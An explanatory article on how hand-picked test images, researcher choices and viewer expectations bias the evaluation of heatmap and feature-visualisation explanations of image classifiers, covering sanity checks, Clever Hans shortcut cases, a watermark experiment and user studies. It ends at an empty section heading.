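# Hand-picked test images in interpretability research and the bias they introduce

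## How explanations of image models are shown and where hand-picking enters

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. For image models, researchers often present their findings as pictures. A researcher feeds a photograph (the test image) into the model, uses an explanation method to compute which parts of the photograph or of the model account for the output, and publishes the result as an image beside the original. Readers often judge the method by a handful of these images. Hand-picking means choosing which ones to show after seeing how the explanations look, or based on how they are expected to look. It can be unintentional, but the published examples are still no longer a fair sample of what the method does.

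The model is usually an image classifier, a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "spoon". The class with the highest score is the prediction. Current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical operations. These operations use adjustable numbers called weights, which an automatic procedure has tuned on labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rule a network uses to tell a gazelle from a goat, and there are far too many weights to read. Explanation methods try to show how the network reaches its predictions.

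### Heatmaps and gradients

A heatmap, or saliency map, marks how much each region of an image influenced the model's score. The number behind each pixel or region is its attribution. The basic recipe comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who start from a model simple enough to understand at a glance. Suppose the score for class c were a weighted sum of the pixels:

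S_c(I) = w · I + b

A pixel with a large weight would then matter a lot and a pixel with a weight near zero hardly at all. A real network is not a weighted sum. Close to any particular image I₀, however, a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀

For each pixel, the derivative is roughly the change in the gazelle score divided by the small change in the pixel that caused it. Backpropagation, which is also used for training, computes all these derivatives in a single pass. A colour image has three values per pixel and therefore three derivatives, so Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value and draw it as brightness.

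Gradient maps tend to look speckled. They can also miss features that matter greatly to the score, because the derivative can be small once the score has levelled off. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), one of many proposed refinements, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this some fifty times and averages the maps. Grad-CAM, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents alongside the plain gradient, uses a chosen layer further inside the network. The layer's output consists of feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image a particular pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part. Software then stretches the resulting coarse map to the size of the photograph.

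### Units and feature visualisations

Other methods explain a part of the network instead of a single prediction. A unit is one neuron or one feature map, and anyone with access to the model can measure its activation for any image. To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher can search a dataset for the images that activate it most, or create an image that activates it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, create the image. They start with random noise, compute how each pixel affects the unit's activation, adjust all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeat for 2,560 steps. The resulting synthetic image, called a feature visualisation, activates the unit strongly.

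A single visualisation can mislead even when it is made correctly. Olah and colleagues show a unit whose visualisation looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated several different images for the unit, some had no eyes, and fur texture proved the better interpretation. The real photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with about the right colour and texture.

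### What "a good explanation" can mean

People call a heatmap good for at least three reasons. The marked region may match the object's location. The heatmap may be faithful to the model, meaning that it marks what drove the score. Or it may be useful, meaning that it helps people do some task better, such as predicting the model's next mistake.

A heatmap can easily look right to a viewer without being faithful to the model. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise boats by the water around them. A heatmap that highlights the hull would look right but misrepresent the model. One that highlights the water would be faithful, and useful to an engineer looking for that flaw, even though it leaves out the boat. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates "correctness", its word for faithfulness, from "coherence",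 which is agreement with what people already know and believe. Looking at a heatmap tests its coherence, so if it seems odd, the viewer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

### Where the researcher chooses

Turning a trained model's output into a printed figure involves many decisions, and the choice of test image determines much of the result. Smilkov and colleagues found that their averaging method helped most when the object was surrounded by a uniform background. They also found that a rival method, guided backpropagation, gave very sharp maps on some images but tended to fail on uniform backgrounds. A reader shown birds against the sky could easily rank the two methods differently from a reader shown birds in undergrowth.

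The researcher also chooses which class to explain. A heatmap explains one score at a time, so for a photograph of a monkey holding a spoon, it can explain the score for either object. When several networks perform about equally well, the researcher can also choose among them, and *X Hacking* (2024) describes this freedom as a way to get whatever explanation someone wants. Grad-CAM also requires a choice of layer. The last convolutional layer is customary, but an earlier one has a finer grid and gives a different heatmap.

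Hand-picking can also enter through a method's settings. Smilkov and colleagues chose a noise level of 10 to 20% by looking at the resulting maps, and they noted that the ideal level varies with the image. Researchers who therefore set the level separately for each image are adjusting each explanation until it looks good.

Even the colour scale matters, and the same researchers call the step from numbers to colours "surprisingly nuanced". Researchers must decide whether to show negative gradients differently from positive ones or to show only their size. A few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest, and unless the researcher caps them (capping at the 99th percentile was enough in this case), the map may be almost entirely black. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. This gives a crisper picture, but some of the crispness may come from the photograph itself, and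 where black has the value zero, these methods can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

Combining two classes, two models, four noise levels and three colour treatments gives 48 versions of the figure for one photograph, and each additional photograph adds another 48. None of these choices is improper in itself, since every figure needs some colour scale, but researchers introduce bias when they choose according to how the result looks.

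Finally, someone chooses which pictures go into the paper. Olah and colleagues disclose this choice in a caption, where they describe a set of visualisations of random combinations of units as "hand-picked for interpretability". Their appendix shows every feature map in the network, so readers can at least check how typical the single-unit examples are.

### Intent, accident and expectation

Deliberate cherry-picking is the easiest form of hand-picking to define. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines it for statements about what would have changed a model's decision. An explanation counts as cherry-picked if the provider's own ranking rule does not put it first. In the paper's example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with more income and two more years of work.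 Changing her recorded gender would also have got her the loan. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, so it should have given the one about gender, but it leaves that out.

Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picked explanations are very hard to detect from outside, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure. Valid explanations for the same case vary so much that the variation often hid the effect of cherry-picking on the usual quality measures. A provider can also look at the candidate explanations first and then announce a reasonable-sounding rule that favours the convenient one. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure beforehand rather than relying on detection. They did not study heatmaps, but heatmaps also allow many defensible outputs and a flexible procedure.

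Researchers can bias their choice of images without intending to. For example, a researcher tries a new method on a few dozen photographs, drops some because the object is small or the map "didn't come out", and keeps the clear ones because they communicate well. Statisticians use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices a study leaves open, which the researcher can settle, knowingly or not, in favour of the expected result. *X Hacking* repeats their warning that any choice based on the data rather than on a plan made in advance is vulnerable to this bias, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

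Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already expects. Choosing test images at random does not prevent it, because it affects how viewers judge the explanations. A viewer who knows that the photograph shows a bird takes a smudge near the head for a beak, and would have taken a lower smudge for a wing just as readily.

### Four good pictures out of twenty

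Selection by itself can carry a weak method a long way. Suppose a method gives a plausible heatmap on 30% of images, each image independent of the others, and a researcher who needs four examples for a figure looks at 20. On average six will be good. The chance of finding at least four is

1 − Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20−k) ≈ 0.89

or 89%. Had the researcher drawn four images at random and printed whatever came out, the chance that all four looked good would have been 0.3⁴, about 0.8%. More searching rescues worse methods: with a success rate of only 10%, fifty images yield four good ones 75% of the time.

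Now take the reader's side, and compare this method with one that succeeds on 90% of images. If both researchers pick from 20, the better method fills the figure practically every time and the poorer one 89% of the time, so four good pictures favour the better method by a factor of only 1.1. With random draws the figures are 66% and 0.8%, and the same four pictures favour it by a factor of 81. The reader sees an identical page in both cases. What it is worth depends on how many images the researcher looked at, a number that the figure itself does not contain. (How many images a firm conclusion needs is a separate calculation.)

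### Leavitt and Morcos's critique

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give the best-known statement of the general problem in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argue that researchers too often fail to check whether a method faithfully represents the model and whether the individual examples shown represent the phenomenon they illustrate. Pictures make both questions easy to overlook, because a striking graphic produces a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate.

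They give three reasons against relying on inspection by eye. No one can look through enough combinations of models, images and settings to verify a claim. Inspection also invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, of samples that overstate some property. And it can work like a Rorschach test, in which people read their own ideas into an inkblot, reinforcing the researcher's biases and adding degrees of freedom. They want researchers to start with intuition, then state hypotheses precisely enough to be proved wrong and test them by measurement.

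This position paper rests on case studies and includes no count of hand-picked figures, but the cases are strong. In one, heatmaps hardly changed when other researchers scrambled the model's weights. Another is a thought experiment about a unit that responds to white noise, the speckle of an untuned television. A method that searches for the unit's "optimal" input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it.

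The early heatmap papers were also more careful about selection than the critique might suggest. Simonyan and colleagues state that they chose the test images for their saliency figure at random. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200, printed cases where their method helped little next to cases where it helped a lot, and put more than 200 examples online. But they had no ground truth to measure against, so they still had to judge the maps by eye. Their criterion was "visual coherence", meaning whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. A perfectly faithful heatmap of the imaginary boat classifier above would fail that test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes visual comparison as the priority throughout this first stage of heatmap research.

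A field that rewards pictures selects methods as well as images. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) complain that researchers tailor images to look compelling and so overfit their explanation techniques to human intuition. They disagree with the call for more measurement on one point, because a benchmark needs a correct answer to compare with and explanations usually have none. In their view, a score invented without one is advertising. They want researchers to say first what an explanation is for and then test whether it serves that purpose.

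### How common judgement by example has been

Nauta and colleagues made the most careful count. They searched twelve major conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title, found 606, and kept 361 after screening. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method:

| How the 312 papers evaluated their method | Share |
|---|---|
| Anecdotal evidence only | 33% |
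| Some quantitative evaluation | 58% |
| A study with human subjects | 22% |

The last two rows overlap. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while user studies stayed at around a fifth. An earlier review of 190 studies up to 2017 found that just 21% included any evaluation beyond toy examples, so practice seems to have improved, although the two samples come from different venues. The newer sample covers text and tables as well as images, and its title search would miss *SmoothGrad*. A paper counted as "quantitative" may not have tested faithfulness, since 73 of the papers measured only one property, often coherence.

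In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They found 253 with terms that suggested human evaluation and 128 that had carried one out, or 0.7% of the total. The figure is almost certainly too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and required a word like "human" or "user" right before one like "evaluation" or "interview". It would miss a paper whose abstract says "we recruited 60 participants". *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey that had already located 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers about eighty in medicine alone. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. A more informative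 result is that 46% of the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts used such terms had tested nothing on people.

Researchers who apply explanation methods check them less often than those who invent them. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) reviewed 187 application papers from 2016 to 2022, most of which used one of two popular attribution tools. They found that 81% had not evaluated the explanations in any way, not even with a case study.

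More recent papers make the same complaint but give no comparable count. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which covers the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer the internals of networks, calls evaluation on tasks that aren't cherry-picked "relatively uncommon". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) finds that many works still lack rigorous comparisons and do not test whether their results hold across architectures, datasets and tasks. Nauta and colleagues' 33% is therefore the firmest of these figures for the share of papers that evaluate by example alone, but it may be too high for current work because the share was already falling by 2020.

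## Heatmaps that look right whatever the model has learned

In one of the case studies behind Leavitt and Morcos's critique, heatmaps hardly changed when researchers scrambled the model's weights. The weights hold everything a network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same when random numbers replace them contains nothing the network learned, even if it neatly outlines a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this reasoning into a test and found that some widely used methods failed.

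### Scrambling the weights

They mainly tested Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and treated the network as 17 blocks. They replaced the weights of the block nearest the output with random numbers and recomputed the heatmaps, then randomised the next block as well, and continued towards the input until no learned weights remained. In a separate experiment, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact to see how much a heatmap depends on each layer. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing.

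If a model is a simple weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient is just the weights, so changing the weights changes the heatmap.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps before and after using four measures. Two were rank correlations, which measure how similarly the two maps order the pixels by attribution, with 1 for an identical order and about 0 for unrelated maps. One used signed attributions, where a negative value counts against the class, and the other used absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth compares the directions of local edges. On 50 ImageNet images, gradient maps compared with pure noise scored within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so a score well above zero meant real resemblance.

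| Method | What it computes | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score for each pixel | Map changed |
| SmoothGrad | Average of the gradient maps of noisy copies | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the feature maps in a late layer | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Signs changed, outline stayed |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient averaged over a series of images from black to the photograph, times the pixel's value | Signs changed, outline stayed |
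| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Hardly any change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM map times guided backpropagation map | Hardly any change |

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and dataset. For example, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and made a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then made a second map with completely random weights, and it was virtually indistinguishable from the first. A doctor who took the first map as a sign that the network had found the growth plates would have drawn the same conclusion from an untrained network's map.

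The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depends on whether the attributions keep their signs. With signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but with absolute values it stayed high. The shape of the bird also remained visible after many blocks of randomisation, so anyone who saw only absolute values would have noticed little change.

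A method can pass the weight-randomization test and still produce a result that needs explaining. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that as the weights become random, SmoothGrad's clear map of the bird turns into the output of a noisy edge detector rather than dissolving into noise.

### Shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained the small networks until they got more than 95% of these false labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the pictures, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test images.

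The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input changed in sign but still showed the digit clearly, because multiplying by the pixel's value sets the black background to zero. When the researchers multiplied a picture by random numbers instead of a gradient, the picture's structure still dominated the result.

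### The edge detector as a control

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using training data or a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the heatmaps and found it strikingly similar to some of them, especially those from guided backpropagation.

They worked out the reason for a very simple network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter w over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

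∂S/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl, with k and l from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, all nine values of a are the same for every pixel, and so is the gradient. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes and the gradient changes with it. An outline therefore appears even if w is random. The derivation covers one layer, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may hold for deep networks.

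### Why galleries had not revealed the failure

A gallery of heatmaps typically shows many photographs but uses only one trained model, so it can't show whether the heatmaps depend on the model. Testing that requires comparing heatmaps of the same photograph from different models.

Edge detectors also do well on photographs because people usually put their subject near the middle and in focus, so the sharpest outlines often belong to the object named in the label. A method that only traces outlines will therefore look right on most photographs, even if the photographs are chosen at random. If a faithful method and an edge detector each give a plausible picture 90% of the time, plausible pictures from a random sample are not evidence for one over the other, whether the sample has four images or 200. Smilkov and colleagues avoided picking flattering images by drawing 200 at random, but they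 judged the results by whether the highlights fell on the object, so their sample could not have exposed a method that ignores the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues add that viewers risk confirmation bias when they read highlighted edges as the reasons for a prediction.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Nobody in this dispute defends heatmaps that don't depend on the model. The objections concern what a failed test proves.

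*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) recounts an early finding by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, that the method passes the randomization check if the comparison keeps the signs. Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations agree. For this method, then, the problem is displaying absolute values, which hides the part of the explanation that changed.

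Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A network with random weights may still respond to the digit more than to the empty background, so its heatmap will mark the digit, and so will a correct heatmap of the trained network. The two maps look alike because both are right. ImageNet photographs may have the same weakness, as they often show one centred object. In causal terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the model learns and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the two heatmaps over several tasks t to which the image x could belong:

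Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the heatmap, M_t the model trained on task t, and M′ the random model.

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained and a random network ought to produce different maps. In one, each image joined two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's guided backpropagation map marked the espresso, while a random network's map marked both halves. In another, each image held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a ring, and the maps marked whichever the network had been trained to identify, the digit or the added shape. Guided backpropagation does depend on the weights in these cases, so "independent of the model" is too strong as a general description. But the evidence consists of example heatmaps, and the dispute is about whether heatmaps can be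 judged by eye. The revised test is also easy to pass, since the maps need to differ on only one suitable task. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad.

The result can also vary with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the test to models that both locate and name objects, and reports that explanations of one such model, EfficientDet-D0, pass.

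Binder and colleagues criticise the score. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the factor almost vanishes. A method that printed random speckle would therefore get the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks do resemble noise, which may be part of the reason why they did so well.

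A second argument is that while only the upper layers are randomised, the lower ones still work as before. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing built on top of them can, so a faithful heatmap must leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues proved that if a layer has equally many strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are at least five times as large, the weak ones outweigh the strong ones at most about 6% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, the network's 1,000 class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have changed little.

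They also tested the methods on the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. They replaced the 30 highest-rated patches of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how the class score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. This is a serious discrepancy, but the blurring test has its own bias. Blurring changes a patch most where it contains edges, so an edge detector would probably do well too, but they did not include one in the comparison. Several members of the team had also helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly in the randomisation test and well in theirs.

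The randomisation test still works as a pass-or-fail check. Binder and colleagues accept it as evidence of whether randomisation affects an explanation, but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass. Their argument about the lower layers also no longer applies when every layer is random, as in the bone X-ray example. Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for trained and random networks on ordinary digits. On such images, the map is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything.

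### A photographer's tag on the horse pictures

The best-known success of heatmaps dates from 2016, when researchers used them to discover a flaw in a model. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) returned to the case. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. The case involved two classifiers and PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One classifier was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small local patterns over eight regions of the picture and combines the summaries in a weighted sum.

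The researchers explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It starts with the class score and hands it back through the model layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · R_j

where z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit with relevance 4 received 6 from one input and 2 from another, they get 3 and 1. At the end the pixels' attributions add up to the score.

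The two classifiers were almost equally good at recognizing horses, with average precision of 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph carried a small copyright tag. The researchers then checked the dataset and found such tags, which nobody had noticed before, on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Test accuracy could not expose the problem because the test pictures had the tags too.

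The heatmap only suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's prediction stayed virtually the same. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. Both edits appear as individual examples, but they establish reliance on the tag, which no heatmap can do, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and recorded the effect on the output.

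The same classifier is a real counterpart to the imaginary boat classifier that recognises boats by the water. It treated water along the bottom of the picture as evidence for a boat, and when given a shipwreck on land, it predicted an aeroplane.

### Clustering heatmaps over a whole dataset

Finding the tag this way required someone to look at the right heatmap. A strategy that affects a fifth of the pictures has a 41% chance of being absent from four pictures drawn at random (0.8⁴), and one that affects a hundredth will be absent from 20 pictures 82% of the time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore designed a procedure called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, that covers every picture in a class:

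1. Compute an LRP heatmap for each picture.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which links each one to those most like it and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix to judge how many groups there are. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next indicates well-separated groups.
5. Show the few groups to a person, who works out what each has in common.

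SpRAy sorted the horse heatmaps into four groups, centred on a horse with its rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on the tag in upright photographs, and on the tag in wide ones. It also uncovered a flaw in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. Around aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They again checked by intervention, and using a different kind of padding strongly changed the network's output.

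SpRAy groups pictures by their heatmaps before anyone chooses individual examples, so a classifier's habit that appears in many pictures forms a group even if no one expects it. But a person still interprets the groups, and any fault in the heatmaps carries over to them. The layout of the photographs also affects the grouping. Two of the four horse groups involved the same tag and differed only in the picture's orientation. If heatmaps mostly reflect the conspicuous features of a picture, SpRAy will group pictures by those features and list the groups as the classifier's strategies.

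### The watermark experiment of 2026

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility by making three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, a pale translucent watermark covered 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a model could get four out of five answers right from the mark alone. In the balanced version, the mark covered half of each, and the third version had no marks. For each version, they trained five small networks on each of five random splits of the data.

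They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture (guessing would score .5). The confounded networks scored .92 on confounded pictures but .79 on balanced ones, which shows that they had come to rely on the mark. The balanced networks scored about .89 on every version.

Next came the heatmaps. The researchers took the 1,440 test pictures of one split, each with and without the mark, and applied five methods: Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation) and Gradient SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients). They summarised each heatmap by the relative importance of the watermark:

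RIW = (average |attribution| of the watermark's pixels) / (average |attribution| of all pixels)

The mark covered 12% of the picture, so a ratio of 2 means the mark received 24% of all attribution. If heatmaps showed what a model relies on, the ratio should have been high for the confounded networks and much lower for the others. The table gives the average ratio for pictures with the mark, cats and dogs combined. In pictures without the mark, the same area had ratios between 1.0 and 1.2.

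| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without marks | Variation explained by the mark's presence | Variation explained by confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
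| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |
| Edge detector | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39% | none |

The last two columns give R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor accounts for. The presence of the mark accounted for much of the variation, while its link to the class accounted for very little. An edge detector, which has no access to any network, gave ratios in the same range as the explanation methods. Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly reflect conspicuous features of the test picture.

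Their most convincing evidence comes from reversing how brightness was encoded, so that black was 1 and white was 0. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them did as well as before. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the bright watermark *less* attribution than the same area without it, and Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. These methods multiply by the pixel's value or by its distance from zero, so changing the encoding can make a highlighted mark faint in the heatmap. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

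Another experiment used 30,000 images of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole images. With every method except deconvolution, the attribution to brightness rose and fell with the brightness of the test image, whether or not the training data linked brightness to the class.

### How far the conclusion reaches

The ratio uses absolute values, so it could be the same for a confounded network and a balanced one even if they use the mark differently. Suppose the mark's pixels contribute +3 and −3 to the dog score. Their net effect is zero, but the ratio counts them as 6. A balanced network might produce this pattern if it had learned to subtract the mark from the fur underneath, which Clark and colleagues call suppression. In a confounded network, the pixels might all raise the dog score. The signed heatmaps would still differ, as they did for Integrated Gradients in the randomisation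 test.

A heatmap that highlights the mark may also be faithful to a network trained without marks, even though the mark carries no information about cats or dogs. These networks' AUROC fell from .90 on clean pictures to .87 on balanced ones and .85 on confounded ones, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their scores. Clark and colleagues instead require an important feature to have a statistical link to the correct answer. That standard suits someone looking for shortcuts in the training data, but it is different from faithfulness to the model.

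Their claim that attributions are largely independent of the model is also stronger than their results support. When they compared all three kinds of network, training accounted for 8 to 31% of the variation. Confounded networks had a higher ratio than balanced ones under every method, though the difference was small. A researcher could detect it by comparing both networks on 1,440 pictures, but not from one heatmap of one network.

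The experiment also used only one type of network, with three convolutional layers, default settings for the methods, and a large, bright mark. It left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which had done best in the randomisation test. The R² values depend on the contrasts the researchers chose, and marking every dog and no cats might have given a larger effect than 80% against 20%.

The horse study contains a counterexample to the broadest reading, that conspicuousness alone decides the attributions. If it did, the tag should have stood out for both classifiers. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from the horse picture, their deep network's heatmap stayed the same. They had used LRP-αβ at the same settings as Clark and colleagues. The evidence is mostly example pictures, although the deep network's average heatmap for all horses also centred on the middle of the image rather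 than the corner with the tag.

The Fisher vector classifier's reliance on the tag is therefore well established, because cutting and pasting confirmed it. Later work has sometimes relied on weaker evidence. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a different deep network on the same photographs and took high attribution on the tag in one horse picture as confirmation that this network used it too. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a model to flag horses as anomalies among ImageNet pictures and also inferred from heatmaps that it relied on the tags. Both papers may be right, but networks that Clark and colleagues trained without watermarks also produced heatmaps that highlighted the watermark.

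## Viewers who accept explanations of wrong predictions

Drawing test images at random stops a researcher from choosing flattering ones, but the people who judge the explanations still have expectations. Researchers can measure the effect of these expectations by showing people explanations of wrong predictions mixed with explanations of right ones. If an explanation helps a viewer judge the model, she should believe the wrong predictions less often.

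Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran this test on four explanation methods in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations). They recruited 950 people, 50 for each of 19 studies, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. Grad-CAM explains an ordinary network after training. BagNet is a network designed to be readable. It scores small patches of the picture separately for each class and adds up the scores, so its heatmap displays the patch scores themselves. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the picture with prototypes, which are patches from training pictures. ProtoPNet combines the similarities into a score for each class, while ProtoTree is a decision tree in which each fork tests whether one prototype is present.

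### Judging one prediction at a time

In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph, the model's prediction and the explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The scale had four points and no neutral option. The photographs came from ImageNet and a collection covering 200 bird species. The researchers hid the class names so knowing about birds would not help.

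They prepared ten sets of images for each study and gave each set to five people. A set contained five photographs that the model had classified correctly and five that it had got wrong. This fixed quota kept the model's failures in the test, where a gallery of successes would have left them out. The published version of *HIVE* (2022) gives these results, where guessing would produce 50% in both of the first two columns:

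| Method and images | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every study, but participants varied a lot, with standard deviations of 24 to 36 points. For samples of 50, only three of the figures for wrong predictions are clearly above 50%: Grad-CAM and ProtoTree on birds, and BagNet on ImageNet.

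Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the results could also reflect what participants assumed about the classifier's accuracy. Someone who assumes that a classifier is right about 70% of the time will answer "correct" about that often, whatever the explanation looks like. This would have been a reasonable assumption, since the four models score between 67% and 82% on their standard tests. A group that saw no explanations could have distinguished between these possibilities, but the researchers left it out because, with the class names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge by.

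The last column is more informative because a general tendency to say "correct" raises both rates. BagNet's heatmaps on ImageNet and ProtoTree's explanations barely helped viewers tell right predictions from wrong ones. ProtoPNet's explanations did help, although viewers still believed about half of its wrong predictions.

With the prototype methods, viewers relied on their own judgment of similarity. When they chose among ProtoPNet's candidate species, they rated the prototypes of the species they picked 2.9 out of 4 for similarity and those of the species they rejected 2.1. This is a sensible way to use the explanation only if the model's similarity scores agree with people's judgments. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was 0.06, so a viewer could accept a match for a reason that played no part in the prediction.

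### Choosing among four explanations

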